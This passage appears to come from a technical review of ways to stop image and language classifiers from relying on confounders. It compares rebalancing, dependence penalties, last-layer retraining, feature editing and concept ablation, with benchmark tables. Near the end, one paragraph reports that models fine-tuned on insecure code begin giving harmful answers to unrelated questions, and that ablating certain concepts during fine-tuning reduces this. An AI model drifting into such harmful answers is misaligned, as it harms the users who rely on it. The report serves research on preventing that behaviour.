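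The label and confounder matched in 95% of the training images. The table gives the AUROC, multiplied by 100, on inverted test data, where they matched in only 5%. The percentage after each AUROC measures leakage, as how often a nearest-neighbour classifier using the 30 most similar images identified the confounder from the task half on balanced data. With no leakage, the classifier would be right 50% of the time.

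| Method | Digits (stroke thickness) | Chest X-rays (sex) | Retina scans (image filter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 88 / 80% | 46 / 85% | 74 / 84% |
| Rebalancing | 97 / 84% | 84 / 67% | 90 / 80% |
| Adversary | 96 / 59% | 64 / 69% | 93 / 76% |
| Adversary, rebalanced | 96 / 55% | 72 / 61% | 92 / 65% |
| Distance correlation | 92 / 64% | 49 / 76% | 88 / 77% |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 98 / 52% | 85 / 54% | 98 / 55% |
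| Mutual information | 98 / 48% | 85 / 52% | 97 / 53% |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 97 / 52% | 84 / 50% | 97 / 54% |
| MMD | 91 / 72% | 49 / 82% | 82 / 88% |
| MMD, rebalanced | 97 / 98% | 77 / 60% | 93 / 96% |

On the X-rays, plain training scored 46, slightly worse than random ranking. Rebalancing alone raised the score to 84, while distance correlation alone raised it only to 49. Together they reached 85, so nearly all the improvement came from rebalancing.

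The retina scans give the strongest evidence for adding a penalty. Distance correlation raised the score on these scans from 90 to 98, although the rebalanced networks varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 9 points over five training runs. On balanced retina scans, plain training scored 92, rebalancing 96, and rebalancing with distance correlation 99. All the methods scored 98 or 99 on scans without the artificial filter, so the combination recovered nearly all the points lost to the filter. On balanced X-rays, rebalancing scored 88 with or without distance correlation, compared with 79 for plain training.

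### Why distance correlation needed rebalanced data

The penalty pushes the task half and the confounder half towards independence, but the label and the confounder they are trained to predict are not independent. If the two match in 95% of examples, a task half that contained exactly the label and a confounder half that contained exactly the confounder would have a distance correlation of 0.9. On confounded data, the network can therefore lower the penalty by predicting worse. Rebalancing removes this conflict by making the label and the confounder independent, so perfect halves would be independent too.

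This explains why distance correlation did so much better on rebalanced data. But mutual information is also zero only under independence, and it scored 85 on the X-rays without rebalancing. The marker example suggests why. The table compares three possible contents of the task half, assuming that the confounder half records the marker exactly. The prediction loss is averaged over the two labels, as in the benchmark.

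| Task half contains | Prediction loss | Distance correlation with the marker | Mutual information with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and marker | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Sign only | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

With distance correlation, the sign-only half never has the lowest total loss of the three. A task half that uses both clues is best up to λ = 0.28, and an empty one is best above that. With mutual information, the sign-only half is best for every λ between 0.32 and 0.63. Mutual information is small for a loose association and large for a near-copy, so it can penalise the marker heavily and the sign only slightly. With distance correlation, the two penalties are closer in size.

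If the sign is more reliable, and right in 99% of images, the sign-only half becomes best under distance correlation too, for λ between 0.18 and 0.36. This fits the benchmark, where distance correlation alone helped somewhat on the digits and retina scans, which are easy to classify, but hardly at all on the X-rays.

Results at other strengths of confounding also suggest a conflict. When 98% of the digits matched, distance correlation alone improved the inverted score by about 10 points, while rebalancing and several combined methods improved it by 25 to 30. On the X-rays, the adversary got worse when confounding exceeded 90%, unless the data were rebalanced.

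Still, the choice of measure may not fully explain the success of mutual information. Müller and Berens estimated it with a second network, which they trained on many extra batches after each update of the main network. On the digits this took 501 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation on rebalanced data and 1 minute for rebalancing alone. On the X-rays the times were 52, 3 and 2 minutes.

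A penalty on dependence given the label would avoid the conflict without rebalancing, because the sign and the marker are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. The benchmark did not include such a penalty, and Kavak and colleagues, who tested several, did not compare them with simple oversampling. The closest method to oversampling in their comparison was GroupDRO, which came close to DISCO on Waterbirds but did worse on FairFace.

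### Good predictions from features that reveal the confounder

After rebalancing, the digit classifier scored 97 on inverted data, but stroke thickness could still be predicted from its task half 84% of the time, slightly more often than after plain training. Rebalancing stops the confounder from helping to predict the label, but doesn't remove it from the features. A linear classifier can give no weight to a direction that a nearest-neighbour classifier could still use to predict the confounder.

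This leakage may be harmless to a hospital that uses only the finished classifier. It matters more if someone else reuses the features, because a new last layer trained on confounded data could pick up the confounder again. Distance correlation on rebalanced data reduced leakage to between 52% and 55% on all three datasets, a clearer advantage over rebalancing alone than its AUROC scores show.

MMD did the opposite on two datasets. With rebalancing, leakage rose to 98% on the digits and 96% on the retina scans, well above the level after plain training. Müller and Berens suggest that kernel measures may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that their MMD penalty only compares the distributions of the two halves. It is zero when the halves are identical, but also when they hold two unrelated features that each appear in 50% of the images. The penalty therefore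 can't distinguish the ideal solution from a complete failure, and a network can bring it to zero by storing the same mixture of label and confounder in both halves.

This also shows in the predictions. MMD lowered the score of the rebalanced X-ray classifier from 84 to 77.

The gain depends on how strong the confounding is. On the digits, no method improved much on plain training until more than 85% of the images matched. On the retina scans, improvements appeared at 90% to 93% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods helped at 70% to 85%, perhaps because the fluid around the lungs is hard to see and even a modest link with the patient's sex can sway the prediction.

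### Rebalancing only the last layer

Retraining a whole network on balanced data may be unnecessary if its features already contain the true signal and only the last layer gives the confounder too much weight. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) therefore trains a network normally, then freezes its features and fits a new last layer to held-out images with equal numbers from each combination of label and confounder. Only the held-out images need confounder labels.

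Earlier experiments had found some improvement even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that long training squeezes each class's features into a single point dominated by the common groups, while the features of held-out images stay spread out. They found no sign of this within the usual training time on four standard datasets.

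A new last layer did no better than plain training when the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out data was better balanced. The gain therefore came from balance, and the method is a form of rebalancing that needs little compute.

Hill and colleagues reach the same conclusion about automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which needs no confounder labels to fit the new layer. Apart from a correction for class sizes, AFR weights each held-out image in proportion to

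exp(−γ × p)

where p is the probability that the original classifier gave to the correct label and γ is a setting. Images that the classifier got wrong thus count for more. In the marker example with γ = 3.5, the 5% of images that contradict the marker receive almost half of the total weight, so AFR nearly balances the groups without knowing them. This works because the original classifier follows the marker. If its mistakes came mostly from blurred images or wrong labels, AFR would emphasise those instead.

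On the brain scans described earlier, a balanced last layer closed less of the gap than the best control-variable refit.

### When each rare group has eight images

Rebalancing can repeat rare images but can't add to their variety. Delzer and Bender tested cases with very few rare images. Most of their training sets had 800 images, and each rare group made up 1% of the data, so it had eight images for training and two for validation. In the symmetric versions, 98% of each class had the confounder value typical of that class. In the asymmetric versions, only one class had this imbalance, and the other was split evenly.

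The tasks included judging the brightness of a square against a background of varying brightness, recognising smiles in photographs with a watermark of varying opacity, and detecting cancer in tissue images whose colour depended on the hospital. One dataset, which was left unmodified, contains 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, whose stage of development correlates with their size. Its smallest group had 93 training images.

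The comparison covers five ways of correcting the same trained network:

- **DFR** refits the last layer on equal-sized groups.
- **GroupDRO** updates the whole network, with more weight on the groups that have the highest loss.
- **P-ClArC** removes the confounder's direction from the network's features.
- **RR-ClArC** is the gradient penalty from *From Hope to Safety*, which makes the output less sensitive to that direction.
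- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** adds artificial images to the training data.

The percentages below are the published scores averaged over all nine versions of the datasets. The first column is the mean of the four groups' accuracies.

| Correction | Average over the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| GroupDRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
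| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

Here the penalty clearly beats both forms of rebalancing, but the conditions put DFR at an unusual disadvantage. Delzer and Bender reused the training images for DFR because holding some out would have left even fewer for training the original network. In most cases the network had already memorised the 32 images in the balanced subset and classified them all correctly, so there was almost no loss left to learn from. They also applied GroupDRO to an already trained network, although researchers normally use it from the start of training.

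The ranking changed on the follicles, where rare images were less scarce. DFR reached 82.7% there and the penalty 79.8%. On the asymmetric tissue images, the penalty did not improve on the uncorrected network (75.1% against 75.4%), while DFR scored 81.8%.

CFKD's first place is stronger evidence for better data than for a different training loss. A generative model changes each image just enough to reverse the classifier's answer, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. For example, if a classifier relies on a marker to detect disease, CFKD would add images of diseased patients without the marker. CFKD thus rebalances the data with new images instead of repeated ones.

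In these experiments, a network trained on unconfounded data stood in for a human expert as the teacher. None of the other methods had access to such a network. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors, so an independent test would be useful.

All the methods except CFKD need to know which images contain the confounder. Delzer and Bender tried to get this information by clustering saliency maps, but got no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. With estimated labels, the penalised network's accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. The penalty was also hard to tune. The researchers searched λ from 0.1 to 10 million and found that small changes in the settings could drastically alter the result.

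Rebalancing is even harder with several confounders. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that the groups shrink with each additional confounder. If the marker example had three independent markers, each matching the diagnosis in 95% of images, only one image in 8,000 would contradict all three. A dependence penalty can treat the three markers as one vector and doesn't need groups of equal size, but it can't supply the missing images either.

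### Removing the confounder from a trained network

P-ClArC is the simplest kind of model editing in the comparison. If h is an image's list of features, v is the confounder's direction (scaled to length 1) and r is the average list of features for images without the confounder, the edited features are

h − (h · v)v + (r · v)v

Every image then has the same value along v. In the marker example, this makes the marker look absent from every image. The log-odds of the best predictor become ±1.39 − 2.94, which is always negative, so the model classifies every patient as healthy. Refitting the last layer with the marker hidden fixes this. The best predictor then has log-odds of ±1.39, which is the sign-only classifier, even though the training labels are still confounded.

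Refitting takes little compute, and Delzer and Bender's version usually finished in one or two minutes. But real features rarely separate cleanly. If v also contains part of the true signal, the projection removes that part from every image.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate a network's features better. They convert the features into a much longer list in which most entries are zero, and then reconstruct the original features from it. Ideally, each entry represents one recognisable thing. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues find the 1% of entries that correlate most strongly with the confounder, set them to zero, and pass the reconstructed features to the unchanged last layer.

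They compared this with DFR and with subsampling, which trains on equal-sized groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent when 25 or 200 images per group had confounder labels. The confounder in the skin-lesion images is a coloured bandage. ResNet-50 and AlexNet are standard image networks.

| Task and network | Plain training | DFR (25 / 200) | Subsampling (25 / 200) | Sparse autoencoder (25 / 200) |
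|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 20.6 / 73.0 | 27.7 / 58.1 | 74.9 / 74.8 |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6 | 47.0 / 66.1 | 45.2 / 66.5 | 52.8 / 58.9 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 58.4 / 57.0 | 53.1 / 72.1 | 41.2 / 50.3 |

With 25 labelled images per group, editing did far better than rebalancing on the skin-lesion task, because finding an entry that responds to bandages takes fewer examples than learning to classify lesions. Editing reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.3% even when all the labelled images showed harmless lesions. But it gained little from more labels. With AlexNet, rebalancing overtook it on the skin-lesion task and was better throughout on Waterbirds. Ahsan and colleagues attribute the stable ResNet-50 results to entries that clearly represent the bandages. When no entry clearly represents the confounder, setting entries to zero leaves part of it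 in place or removes part of the signal.

### Subtracting what a prompt has learned

Language models can also be edited through a soft prompt, a series of trainable vectors placed in front of a text to adapt the model to a task without changing its weights. In *When Prompts Interact*, Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a soft prompt to predict the label. They then use a linear approximation of the model to learn how this prompt would have to change to predict the confounder. Finally, they combine the prompt with this change, scaled by a factor λ, to counteract the prompt's reliance on the confounder.

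The tests used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and five text datasets in which the positive label was five times as common with the confounder as without it, or the reverse. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is about 0.5 for random ranking here because half the texts are positive. When the test data reversed the link between the confounder and the label, the method scored 0.788 on online comments, while a simpler version without the linear approximation scored 0.534. On clinical text from the MIMIC database, both versions scored below 0.5 in one setting, and the full method scored only slightly above 0.5 in the other.

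Sheng and colleagues report higher average scores for their method than for GroupDRO, DFR, invariant risk minimisation and an adversary on nearly all five datasets. They did not test a penalty on dependence given the label. The method's advantage over its simpler version disappeared with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, where both scored 0.91.

As with rebalancing, predictions sometimes improved even though the model's internal features still encoded the confounder. On two datasets, the confounder had less influence on the prediction but remained easy to decode from those features. On the clinical text, it had less influence and was also harder to decode.

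### When the cue is in all the training data

Dependence penalties and rebalancing both need examples that break the usual link between label and confounder. Model editing can work without such examples, because a person can look at what the network has learned and decide which parts are irrelevant.

One test uses Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. The task is to tell nurses from professors, and in the training data all the nurses are women and all the professors are men. A simple classifier built on a small language model's features scored 63% on data without this link, but 93% when the training data also lacked the link. In a method called SHIFT, a person inspects the sparse-autoencoder entries with the most influence on the classifier and removes those related to gender. After this and some further training, the original classifier also reached 93%.

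The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too easy to show much. The post deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and trains a classifier on the remaining text. With features from an earlier layer, this classifier reached 93.7% without a sparse autoencoder. At the layer used in the SHIFT experiment, it reached only 86.5%, close to SHIFT's 88.5% before further training. Removing just the ten autoencoder entries that respond directly to individual words gave 85.6%, almost as good as removing all 55 selected entries.

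SHIFT may thus have succeeded here mainly by indirectly deleting gendered words. A reply to the post accepts that word deletion does as well on this task, but notes that SHIFT can also reveal a correlation nobody had thought of. That would be an advantage over word lists and over penalties that need a recorded confounder, but showing it requires a task in which the confounder isn't a handful of words.

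kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove the unwanted concept during training instead of afterwards. They look for directions in a language model's internal features that fine-tuning has changed or that a sparse autoencoder has separated, and a person reads example texts to work out what each direction represents. During fine-tuning, they remove the unwanted directions from the features and from the training signal. The model therefore has to solve the task in another way, much as the refitted classifier in the marker example had to use the sign. Once training is over, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

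In one test, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but a stereotype linking gender and profession gave the same answer in every training example. In another, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions, and the model had to learn which one to ignore. In some cases, accuracy on test data that reversed the misleading link rose from almost 0% to almost 100%. No method that relies on exceptions to that link could achieve this with the same training data.

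The technique also works on problems other than classification errors. Language models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Removing directions associated with crime, violence or secrecy during this fine-tuning made these answers 18 times rarer in one model and 6 times rarer in another. Both models could still write insecure code.

The method uses a person's judgement in place of the missing exceptions, so the result depends on finding directions with a clear meaning. It failed when the model had to tell a question about subject–verb agreement from one about pronouns, because kh4dien and colleagues could not isolate the two grammatical concepts. Removing one concept also does not determine what the model learns in its place. The model can still use any information about the concept that survives outside the removed directions, and it may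 learn a different misleading cue if that cue also fits all the training data.
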